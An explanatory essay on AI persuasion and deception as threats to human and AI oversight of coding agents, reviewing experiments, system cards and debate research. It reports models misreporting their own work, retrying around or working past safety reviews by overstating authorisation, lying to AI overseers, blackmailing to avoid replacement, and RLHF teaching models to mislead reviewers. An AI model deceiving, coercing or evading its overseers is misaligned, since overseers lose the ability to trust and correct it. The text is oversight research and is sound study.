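Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade by providing information. A model that played on guilt or fear instead might be more persuasive, and its owner would presumably worry about it more. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this in March 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, distinguishing propensity (how often a model tries to manipulate) from efficacy (how much it influences people). Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

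The experiments covered three subjects. In public policy, the model argued for or against a proposal, and participants could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers told participants afterwards that the products and charities were not real.

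Each participant was in one of three conditions:

- Explicit steering: the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to favour the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Non-explicit steering: the model had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.
- Control: the participant read cards that favoured one side, and did not talk to a model.

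This is a stricter control than a chat on no particular topic, because the cards were also written to persuade. The results therefore show what a conversation adds to reading one-sided material, and their size isn't comparable with the 13 points in the debating experiments.

To measure propensity, another model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. At the 8.8% rate, about 37% of five-response conversations would contain at least one cue if cues occurred independently (1 − 0.912⁵). Cues probably cluster, so the true share may be lower.

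The model had a hidden goal in both conditions, so the 8.8% also doesn't measure how often it manipulates people when it has no such goal. Someone deciding how much freedom to give a coding agent would want to know how often it uses these tactics when its only goal is to fix a bug, which this experiment didn't measure.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more persuasion. In public policy, the explicitly steered model used cues more than three times as often as the other version, but the researchers did not detect that it was any better at changing beliefs or getting signatures. Both versions beat the cards on those measures. In the other subjects, explicit steering sometimes made the model better at strengthening beliefs about the funds that people already leaned towards and at reversing their preferences between supplements. Without explicit steering, the model was worse than the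 cards at strengthening preferences about supplements.

The results for individual cues were equally mixed. People were less likely to move in the model's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it attacked an out-group. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons they made. A model might also appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting.

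Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure propensity and efficacy separately, and the evidence supports them. A count of manipulative cues would be a poor substitute for a persuasion score. It could also miss the most effective thing the AI did in the debating experiments, which was to make many confident but inaccurate claims. Such claims contain no appeal to guilt or false urgency, and none of the eight cues is simply a false statement.

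Results also varied by topic and country. Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. Part of the difference between topics may come from the cards, which were unusually persuasive in health. Even so, a company that tested a model on British volunteers discussing taxes would have little basis for predicting its effect on a team of accountants in Mumbai.

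### From the laboratory to the world

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found almost none. If AI can out-argue world champions, it should also be persuading people outside the laboratory. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans did about 90% of that spending. Yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that successful AI persuasion should have led the polls to underestimate Republicans instead.

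This is weak evidence about conversation, because a video can't respond to what a person says, and the studies found that models persuade best when they can. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons. Tadepalli's better evidence is about chatbots that text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of campaigns use them, including that of a West Virginia Democrat who was himself wary of AI. Earlier in the year, NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found that people in the texting business disagreed about whether this would transform campaigning or fail to improve an annoying tool.

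In one campaign that Tadepalli cites, only 1.7% of the voters who got a message replied to the chatbot. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, as in the laboratory, the average shift among all the voters contacted would have been only about 0.2 points (0.017 × 13).

Tadepalli and Simon both attribute the gap largely to attention. Participants in an experiment have agreed to spend 15 minutes reading what the AI writes, while voters can ignore a text message. Tadepalli also suspects that participants don't hold their opinions very firmly to begin with. Simon cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, which is cheaper than the $100 for traditional methods, but not dramatically so.

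Tadepalli also points to covert influence campaigns run from abroad. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none got past level two on a six-level scale of how far such campaigns spread. But the report is from 2024, so it is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do.

Linch weighs the same conflict and rates current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, lower than the experiments alone would suggest. But Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include skills such as building relationships and holding a crowd's attention. A model could be mediocre at those and still be superb at getting one attentive reader to accept a written argument.

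Laboratory tests could also understate what a model can do, because ethics rules limit how researchers may use it. Linch gives the example of a team in Zurich that secretly used GPT-4o to post on r/ChangeMyView. Its accounts used false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor, and changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of users. OpenAI's own test had put the same model at about the 78th. The difference may not be due to the lying, since OpenAI's raters judged the quality of arguments while the Zurich team counted changed minds. Still, the example is a reason not to treat a laboratory score as an upper limit, because an agent trying to get past an overseer wouldn't have to follow a university's ethics rules.

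### Overseers are a different audience

Inattention to campaign messages protects voters from AI persuasion, but overseers mostly lack this protection because their job includes reading what the agent writes. In this respect, a reviewer is more like a paid participant in an experiment than a voter. AI's failure to swing an election is therefore little reassurance to someone who runs a coding agent.

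In other respects, reviewers ought to be harder to persuade. They know the subject, can look at the code, and may have been trained to say no. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). But the more knowledgeable participants were members of the public who had read more about a policy, which gives someone much less expertise than maintaining a piece of software for ten years.

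The closest evidence on professionals comes from a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. MIT Sloan reports that when the consultants questioned the model's suggestions, it often responded with more persuasion, a pattern the researchers call "persuasion bombing". This is worrying because the questioning was supposed to be a check on the model. But a record of the model's tactics doesn't show how often consultants who were right backed down, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

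Overseers also know they are dealing with an AI, unlike the participants in the debating experiments. This may make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which all the participants talked to a language model about matters of taste, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise, but some believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They apparently saw little point in arguing with something whose opinion they couldn't change.

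That explanation may not apply to a coding agent, which does revise its work when a reviewer objects. Reviewers might argue with it because arguing gets results. Someone responsible for a banking system also has more reason to argue than someone discussing exercise.

Warning people that an AI is trying to persuade them may not do much either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had a chatbot promote particular products to shoppers. When the researchers told participants that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products as sponsored, 55.5% still chose one, only slightly fewer than without the warning. When they instead told the model to hide its persuasive intent, the figure dropped to 40.7%. An owner therefore shouldn't assume that a reviewer who knows an agent's goal can resist its persuasion.

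Most of these experiments involve strangers who talk once, whereas a reviewer may work with the same agent for months. The nearest test of a longer relationship comes from research on romance scams, in which criminals gain a victim's trust over weeks before asking for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people exchanged messages for a week with two partners, one human and one AI, believing that both were human. They reported trusting the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators.

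The experiment had so few participants that the difference in compliance comes down to about six people. The participants also didn't know they were talking to a machine, which any reviewer would know. But the experiment measured whether people do what an AI asks after getting to know it, which is much closer to the problem of oversight than measuring their opinions about tax policy.

A request for permission also differs from an opinion in that the answer is usually yes or no. Suppose a reviewer will approve a merge only if they are at least 90% confident that it is safe. An argument that adds 13 points of confidence wins approval if the reviewer started at 80%, but not if they started at 50%. The same persuasive effect could therefore raise q a lot or leave it at zero, depending on how close reviewers already are to saying yes. Without that information, the averages from the opinion experiments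 can't be used to estimate q.

Some tests do use actual requests, but another AI decides whether to grant them. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), researchers told one agent to persuade another, in some tasks to approve something and in one to give up a slot that the first agent wanted. The persuading agent got its preferred slot in 36.3% of runs, compared with 2.7% without the instruction. Another 34.9% of runs ended with no deal, most often because Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the target, offered a compromise and the persuading agent refused it. Against that target, the instruction to persuade usually made the outcome worse for the persuader. An owner who uses a model to approve an agent's actions would therefore have to test that particular model. The results are weak evidence of how a human would respond in the same position.

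A more direct test would give experienced programmers a set of pull requests, some containing a serious fault, and let an agent argue for merging them. A second group would see the same code and test results without the agent's arguments. The difference in how many faulty changes the two groups approved would show how much the agent's persuasion added to q. Repeating the test after the programmers had worked with the agent for several months would show whether familiarity had made them easier to persuade.

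## Tests of whether models try to deceive or manipulate

Persuasion experiments help an owner estimate *q*, the chance that an overseer gives in to a bad request. They help much less in estimating *a*, the chance that the agent makes such a request, because in nearly all of them the researchers told the model to persuade.

Tests of deception and manipulation can measure a model's ability, willingness or initiative. Ability is how often the model succeeds when it tries to deceive someone. Willingness is whether it complies when someone asks it to deceive or manipulate. Initiative is whether it deceives people without being asked, because doing so helps it finish a task.

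Suppose researchers give a coding agent a bug that nobody can fix. They could measure its ability to deceive by telling it to convince programmers that it has fixed the bug and counting how many believe it. They could measure its willingness by counting how often it agrees to try, and its initiative by asking it only to fix the bug and counting how often it reports success.

Only initiative bears directly on how an agent treats its overseer, because overseers don't ask agents to deceive them. Whether an agent writes propaganda on request doesn't establish whether it will describe its own work accurately. For example, it might refuse every such request and still report results from tests it never ran. Ability matters only if the agent tries, which is why the risk formula multiplies q by a. Willingness matters mainly when one person instructs the agent and another reviews its work, as when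 a programmer tells the agent to help get a faulty change past a colleague.

### Ability to deceive

AISI used social deduction games, in which players try to work out what others are hiding, to test AI systems' ability to influence people. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports results from 16,000 people who played with AI systems. The players had an incentive not to share information with an AI partner, but the AI systems were better than humans at getting secrets out of them.

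The games are good evidence that models can deceive people when the rules call for it. But the models presumably did well partly by passing as human, which wouldn't help a coding agent deceive its reviewer.

Gausen considers randomised experiments with real people the gold standard for measuring influence, because the effect depends on the person, the setting and the length of the relationship. They are also the most expensive kind of test. Researchers can measure willingness and initiative more easily, using simulated people, because they only need to know what the model does.

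### Willingness to argue for harmful things

The best-known test of willingness to persuade is the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. In the test, described in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), researchers instruct a model to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, who starts out disagreeing. A third model reads the conversation and judges whether the first model's latest message attempts to persuade, whether or not it would succeed. A separate check identifies refusals, so each message counts as an attempt, a refusal, or neither, such as a reply that discusses a crime only as something to study.

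The test covers 600 statements in six categories, ranging from harmless opinions, such as that cake is better than pie, to conspiracy theories and encouragement of plainly harmful acts such as kidnapping.

APE measures whether a model tries to persuade, not how hard it tries. Kowal and colleagues tried finer scales, but on a 100-point one the judging model did little better than chance. When it only had to decide whether a message was an attempt, it agreed with the majority of three human raters 84% of the time, and 77% of the time on harmful topics. The raters saw an unusually large share of hard cases, so agreement over the whole test is probably higher. When the researchers had five different models judge the same conversations, GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful topics ranged from 56% to 65%. A five-point gap between two models could therefore be due to the choice of judge, but a fifty-point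 gap is unlikely to be.

*Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, August 2025) reported that many leading models would argue for harmful acts when simply told to. GPT-4o did so on 59 of 100 harmful topics, although it refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. Its safety training seems to have covered requests for help with a crime much better than requests to persuade someone to commit one.

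Six months later, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested newer models, with very uneven results:

| Model | Results published | Attempts on plainly harmful topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | August 2025 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4 | August 2025 | About 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | About 30% |
| GPT-5.1 | February 2026 | Near zero |
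| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | Near zero |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | February 2026 | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | February 2026 | About 25% |

Developers can evidently train away almost all of this behaviour, but it can return in a model's next version. Rates for successive releases of Gemini Pro rose and fell with no overall trend. The reasoning setting, which controls how long a model thinks before it answers, greatly changed the rate for Gemini 3 Pro but barely affected the other two. A Gemini 3 Pro score is therefore of little use to an owner who doesn't know which setting the testers used.

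Customers can also train a model to stop refusing. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on examples of their own) through OpenAI's public service and got past the service's filters. The original model refused on 9% to 39% of topics, depending on the kind of harm, while the fine-tuned model almost never refused.

Google's own tests also found that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but Google saw no evidence that it was better at it. Kowal and colleagues object that Google had too little data to tell. On average, the odds that a participant's beliefs changed had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, but the estimate was so uncertain that the increase could have been due to chance. The objection is fair, since failing to detect an increase in such a small sample is very weak evidence that there wasn't one.

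One APE category covers statements that would undermine human control, for example by getting the user to grant the AI root access, which means complete control of a computer. Even the improved models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, refused only 15–20% of the time on this category and on conspiracy theories, up from about 0% for their predecessors. So the near-zero rates in the table don't extend to arguments for giving an AI more power.

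These models argued for root access because their instructions told them to, so the results don't show that they ask for it on their own. Kowal and colleagues note that this differs from a misaligned model slowly building a user's trust. APE mainly tests what a malicious user could get a model to do, so a model that scores zero might still mislead its reviewer.

### Models that misreport their own work

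The evidence on initiative comes largely from system cards, the reports developers publish about their tests of a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests of whether a model is honest about its own work. OpenAI cares about this partly because a model that misrepresents what it did is harder for people to supervise.

In one test, OpenAI gives the model coding tasks that tend to bring out dishonesty. It counts how often the final message is misleading, for example because the model claims to have checked something it didn't, or to be still working in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In the other test, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool isn't available. OpenAI counts how often the model fails to mention this in its answer, and Sol failed to do so ten times as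 often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent such deception, so the models should be more honest in ordinary use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a search for false reports in the records of its models' training. A classifier flags an attempt at a training task when the model's final report contradicts what it did. On a shared set of tasks, it flagged 0.59% of attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% by Mythos 5.1. Anthropic built the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

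Sonnet 4.6 did much worse on another of Anthropic's tests, which measures how honestly models summarise code. It wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, according to an article by Digital Applied (2026) on the Fable 5 system card. Sonnet 4.6's rate on this test is about 140 times its rate in the training records. Newer models did better on both tests, but an owner could conclude that Sonnet 4.6 misreports its work almost never or most of the time, depending on which test they used.

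An owner might also worry about what an agent does after its overseer refuses a request. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a feature called Auto-review, in which a second model blocks commands it considers unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything similar. The test started just after such a refusal. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by retrying much the same command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps that OpenAI had left in the set-up. Astra never tried to get around the refusal. Retrying gives the overseer another chance to make a mistake, though it isn't deception.

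When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found a few cases that came closer to deceiving an overseer. The model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

The same system card calls Mythos 5.1 "less honest under pressure" than other recent Claude models. The pressure comes from instructions to assert things the model knows to be false, and Mythos 5.1 follows them more often when it judges the lie fairly harmless. This shows willingness to deceive when instructed rather than deception on the model's own initiative. It should worry a customer whose supplier writes the agent's instructions more than an owner who writes their own.

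### When the overseer is another AI

Features like Auto-review make it important to know whether one model can mislead another. In November 2026, *Inter-Agent Influence* reported tests of this in three oversight jobs. An AI overseer checked a business proposal against a data protection policy, reviewed code that contained a security flaw, and compared a research report with the plan the scientists had registered in advance. The overseer had grounds to reject every request.

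The researchers told the agent making the request to win approval by persuasion, deception or coercion. They defined persuasion more narrowly than usual, excluding lies and threats. They compared approval rates with those in runs where the agent was not told to influence the overseer.

| Method | Increase in approvals when the agent had the instruction (points) | Increase when it used the method and kept to its instructions (points) |
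| --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Persuasion | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Coercion | 5.7 | 15.0 |

The coercion figures differ so much largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of its runs. The first column therefore reflects both ability and willingness, while the second is closer to ability alone. Both columns probably overstate the effect of the methods, because an agent with the instruction could keep arguing after a rejection, for up to four messages in total, while the comparison runs ended at the overseer's first decision. Some of the extra approvals may have come from the additional chances to persuade the overseer.

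The AI overseers handled threats much better than lies. When they rejected a request after a threat, they called out the coercion 80% of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on their decision. In the deception runs, agents that made a false claim won approval 43% of the time, compared with 27% for those that didn't. The rates were closer in code review, at 48% and 44%. There, overseers often accepted statements that their documents neither confirmed nor contradicted, which the researchers didn't count as false. An overseer that approves a change because of a statement it can't check has failed at its job, even if the statement is true.

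The instructions for persuasion forbade the agents to make things up, but 57% of the persuasion runs contained at least one false claim, compared with 3.5% of the runs without an instruction to influence anybody. Some of the claims may have been honest mistakes, and the persuasion runs could be longer, which left more room for mistakes, but this doesn't convincingly explain all of such a large gap. The agents had to win approval for requests that deserved rejection, and honest arguments for such requests are hard to find.

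This is probably the most useful finding here for someone who deploys an agent. A coding agent told to get its pull request merged is in a similar position whenever its code is faulty. Its owner could instead tell it to fix the bug and describe the result, which would give it less reason to win the reviewer over. The experiment didn't test that change, but making it would take almost no effort.

Relying on an agent to confess is also risky. After the deception runs, the researchers asked each agent whether it had said anything it believed to be false. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview acknowledged all of its false claims, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged 18%.

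The study is a problem for any rule based on a single persuasion score, because no model was consistently the most persuasive across the different jobs. The same was true when the agents were equals. In one setting, two AI researchers worked side by side, and one had a hidden instruction to steer the other towards an unproductive line of research. On average, the instruction raised the second agent's rate of changing direction by 21 points. The increase was more than 62 points when both agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6, while GPT-5.4 had little or no effect. An owner therefore has to test an agent and its AI overseer together, on the kind of work they will do.

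### The blackmail scenarios and newer models

Before 2026, the most famous evidence that models might act against the people overseeing them came from tests in which models resorted to blackmail. In the best-known scenario, from 2025, a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that it was about to be replaced and that the person responsible for replacing it was having an affair. Several leading models of the time threatened, on their own initiative, to reveal the affair. But the researchers had made blackmail an obvious way to avoid being replaced, so the test is a poor guide to how often an agent would threaten someone during ordinary work.

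Newer models differ widely in how readily they make threats, even when told to. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, each model had more than 2,200 coercion runs. Claude Opus 4.6 made a threat in about 0.8% of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in about 0.2%. In the oversight jobs, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run, and in most runs they also used a tool that raised the risk of harm to a named person in the story. A model that won't threaten anyone when told to is unlikely to do it unprompted in the same setting. However, these runs didn't give the models a motive to make threats, unlike the 2025 scenarios, in which the model was about to be replaced.

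Anthropic's later models do better on broader tests of misbehaviour. In its automated behavioural audit, one model puts another through thousands of simulated situations, and a judge scores the second model's behaviour. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to the audit.

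Progress was not steady between the blackmail tests and Opus 5.5. In July 2026, a year after those tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts against a real maintainer. That incident is stronger evidence than the blackmail that a model can deceive on its own initiative, because nobody had designed the situation to elicit deception.

### How much a low rate is worth

A test that finds no deception doesn't show that a model never deceives. If a model deceives nobody in 300 independent runs, its true rate of deception could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an agent that completes 1,000 tasks a month could mislead its reviewer about ten times a month. Six days after publishing its system card for Astra, OpenAI revised it to stress that observing no failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

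An agent's rate of false reports can also be much higher on the tasks that matter than its average over all tasks. An agent that has fixed a bug has no reason to lie about it. Suppose an agent fails at 5% of its tasks and lies only about failures. If 0.2% of all its reports are false, it lies about one failure in 25 (0.002 ÷ 0.05 = 4%). The reviewer most needs an honest report when the work has gone wrong, so an owner should ask for the rate among failed tasks as well as the overall rate.

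The tests may not resemble the job an agent will do. Anthropic lists several blind spots in its audit, including very long tasks, work alongside other agents, and languages other than English. Two of these apply to a coding agent that runs all night with several other agents. Anthropic's rates for false reports come from training, so they describe behaviour on tasks the models were learning from. OpenAI wrote its Auto-review test after Astra's training had finished, so Astra's clean record on it is somewhat better evidence of how Astra would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

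Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model thought it was being tested and that this affected a choice it made. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model look better or worse.

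An owner can check for false reports, at least, without relying entirely on the developer's deception tests. The testing system records which tests ran and which passed, and a simple program can compare that record with what the agent told the reviewer. After a few months, the owner would know how often their own agent makes false reports on their own work, including on the tasks it failed. The comparison would miss any deception that leaves no trace in the record, such as an exaggerated claim about what a user had authorised in conversation.

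## Debate experiments and when judges are misled

A record of test runs can show that an agent never ran a test it claimed to have run. It helps less with claims that take judgement to assess, such as that a rewritten login system is at least as secure as the old one. A reviewer who can't settle such a claim alone could ask a second model to argue against it, read both sides and decide. This approach, called debate, is one of the main methods of scalable oversight, in which weaker overseers supervise systems more capable than themselves.

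Debate experiments are useful even to an owner who never plans to hold a debate. They measure how often a judge picks the right answer while a model argues for the wrong one. This is a closer measure of q, the overseer's chance of giving in, than a shift in someone's opinion about tax policy.

### Why truth is supposed to win

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate to train models on questions that people can't judge directly. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true, useful information. Only one model can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

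"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two models, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds better because it's warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had forgotten about the passport and didn't know about the faster service, but now has only one small point to settle. The models don't have to list every fact about both places, because each looks for the fact that most weakens the other's case.

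The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, the best strategy for both models is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues said that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter.

They also gave a mathematical reason for hope. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a trillion, and how many fall in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and Bob picks it out. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after about 40 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check without counting all the primes. More generally, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, a manageable number of steps) can settle any question in PSPACE, the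 class of problems a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Real debaters aren't perfect, and the original version of debate could require the honest debater to do an exponential amount of computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed versions in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially many. These mathematical results don't account for judges who are tired, rushed or impressed by jargon.

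### A judge who hasn't read the story

Researchers testing debate on people need questions that they can answer but the judge can't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used hard reading comprehension questions about science fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine.

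Suppose two debaters argue about why a captain in a story turns her ship around, and the judge hasn't read the story. The right answer is that she has discovered a distress call was fake, and the wrong one is that her crew was about to mutiny. The debater assigned to defend the wrong answer quotes an officer who tells the captain that nobody will follow her down to the planet, which seems decisive. The other debater then quotes the next line, in which the officer laughs and hands her the landing plan. The judge can now see that the first debater left out a line that changes the meaning of the quote.

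Consultancy is the same task without the opponent. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. In the example, the judge would have to think to ask what the officer did next. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval, where the person approving can't tell a true answer from one that only sounds true. Consultancy also resembles code review, in which the agent is often the only one to describe its work, although a coding agent is presumably wrong less than half the time.

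Most of the 19 debaters and judges came from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate did no better than consultancy, perhaps because GPT-4 wasn't yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving.

The wrong verdicts suggest why skilled debaters changed the result. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. After human consultancies, 52% of the wrong verdicts came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. More skilled debaters should miss less, while more skilled consultants should mislead judges more often by obscuring evidence.

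### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested that prediction with models as the experts, again on science fiction stories that the judge couldn't see. A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

| Procedure | Accuracy of human judges | Accuracy of AI judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
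| Judge answers without help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive without telling them which answers were right. In one method, a model wrote up to 16 versions of an argument and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. With AI judges, verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

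A little arithmetic explains most of this. Let c be the chance that the judge believes a consultant who is right, and w the chance that the judge believes one who is wrong. Since each case comes up half the time,

accuracy in consultancy = ½ × (c + 1 − w)

If consultants are equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer, and they convince the judge 90% of the time when arguing for the right one and 40% of the time when arguing for the wrong one, the judge is right 75% of the time. Better rhetoric might raise those rates to 95% and 60%. The judge's accuracy would then fall to 67.5%, because consultants arguing for the right answer already win most of the time, so extra skill mainly helps those arguing for the wrong one. If consultants always won, the judge would be right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

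In a debate the two sides can't both win, so skill that they share cancels out. Khan and colleagues gave each debater an Elo rating, the system that chess players use, with separate ratings for arguing the right answer and the wrong one. The chance that the right answer wins is

P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((F − T)/400))

where T is the rating of the debater defending the truth and F is the rating of the one defending the falsehood. Adding 200 points to both changes nothing. Accuracy improves only if T rises faster than F, which is what happened on these stories: as models became more persuasive, their advantage when arguing for the truth grew.

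*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found an effect in the same direction with a model trained to debate. After training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, while judges became more accurate.

An owner therefore can't judge how dangerous an agent is from its persuasion score without knowing whether anyone will argue against the agent. But the favourable result also depended on quotations the judge could trust. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a dishonest debater could invent another version of the story. Irving and colleagues had made the same point about a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the judge never sees how the coin landed.

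### When the judge can see everything

A judge who hasn't seen the story may be a poor model for a code reviewer, who can read the code. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with AI judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy throughout. It was clearly better than having the judge answer alone only where the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Elsewhere it made little difference, and a judge as strong as the debaters did worse with a debate than without one. More persuasive debaters improved the judges' accuracy only slightly.

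Much of debate's success on the stories may therefore have come from getting evidence to the judge. Consultancy is also easy to beat, because researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. To correct for this, the same team looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text questions without a hidden source, it chose correctly 84% of the time, and judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong.

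A judge who believed that consultant every time would score 84% and catch none of its mistakes, so an overseer's overall accuracy can look fine while q is close to 100%. When an opponent replied, judges accepted somewhat fewer of the right answers but rejected many more of the wrong ones. That is usually better for an owner, since delaying a good merge does much less harm than approving a disastrous one.

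In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) revisited this problem with newer models. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The judge saw the whole problem and the solution. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, including one with Claude Opus 4.6 as debater and Claude Opus 4.5 as judge. In those three, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and weren't noticeably harsher on correct ones. In the other two, the critic made no detectable difference.

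In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was not better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once there was a critic, treating its objection as evidence in itself. Because these two differences occurred together, the experiment can't separate their effects, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

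A single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit of debate, and removing the back-and-forth rebuttals had no measurable effect. The owner of a coding agent could therefore have another model write one short critique of each pull request. Ideally the critique would include an input that makes the code fail, because the reviewer could run it without having to trust either model.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

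A model can learn to mislead its judges even if nobody wants it to. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people approve of, even when those answers are wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback affects reviewers' judgments. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems, then asked people to judge the answers. For the questions, evaluators could read the passage but had only three minutes. For the programming problems, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code.

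| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers that people approved before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, with a reward learned from judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward learned from general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly got better at the tasks. The student programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being lazy. But those programs were harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so the students relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's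 program passed every test the student wrote.

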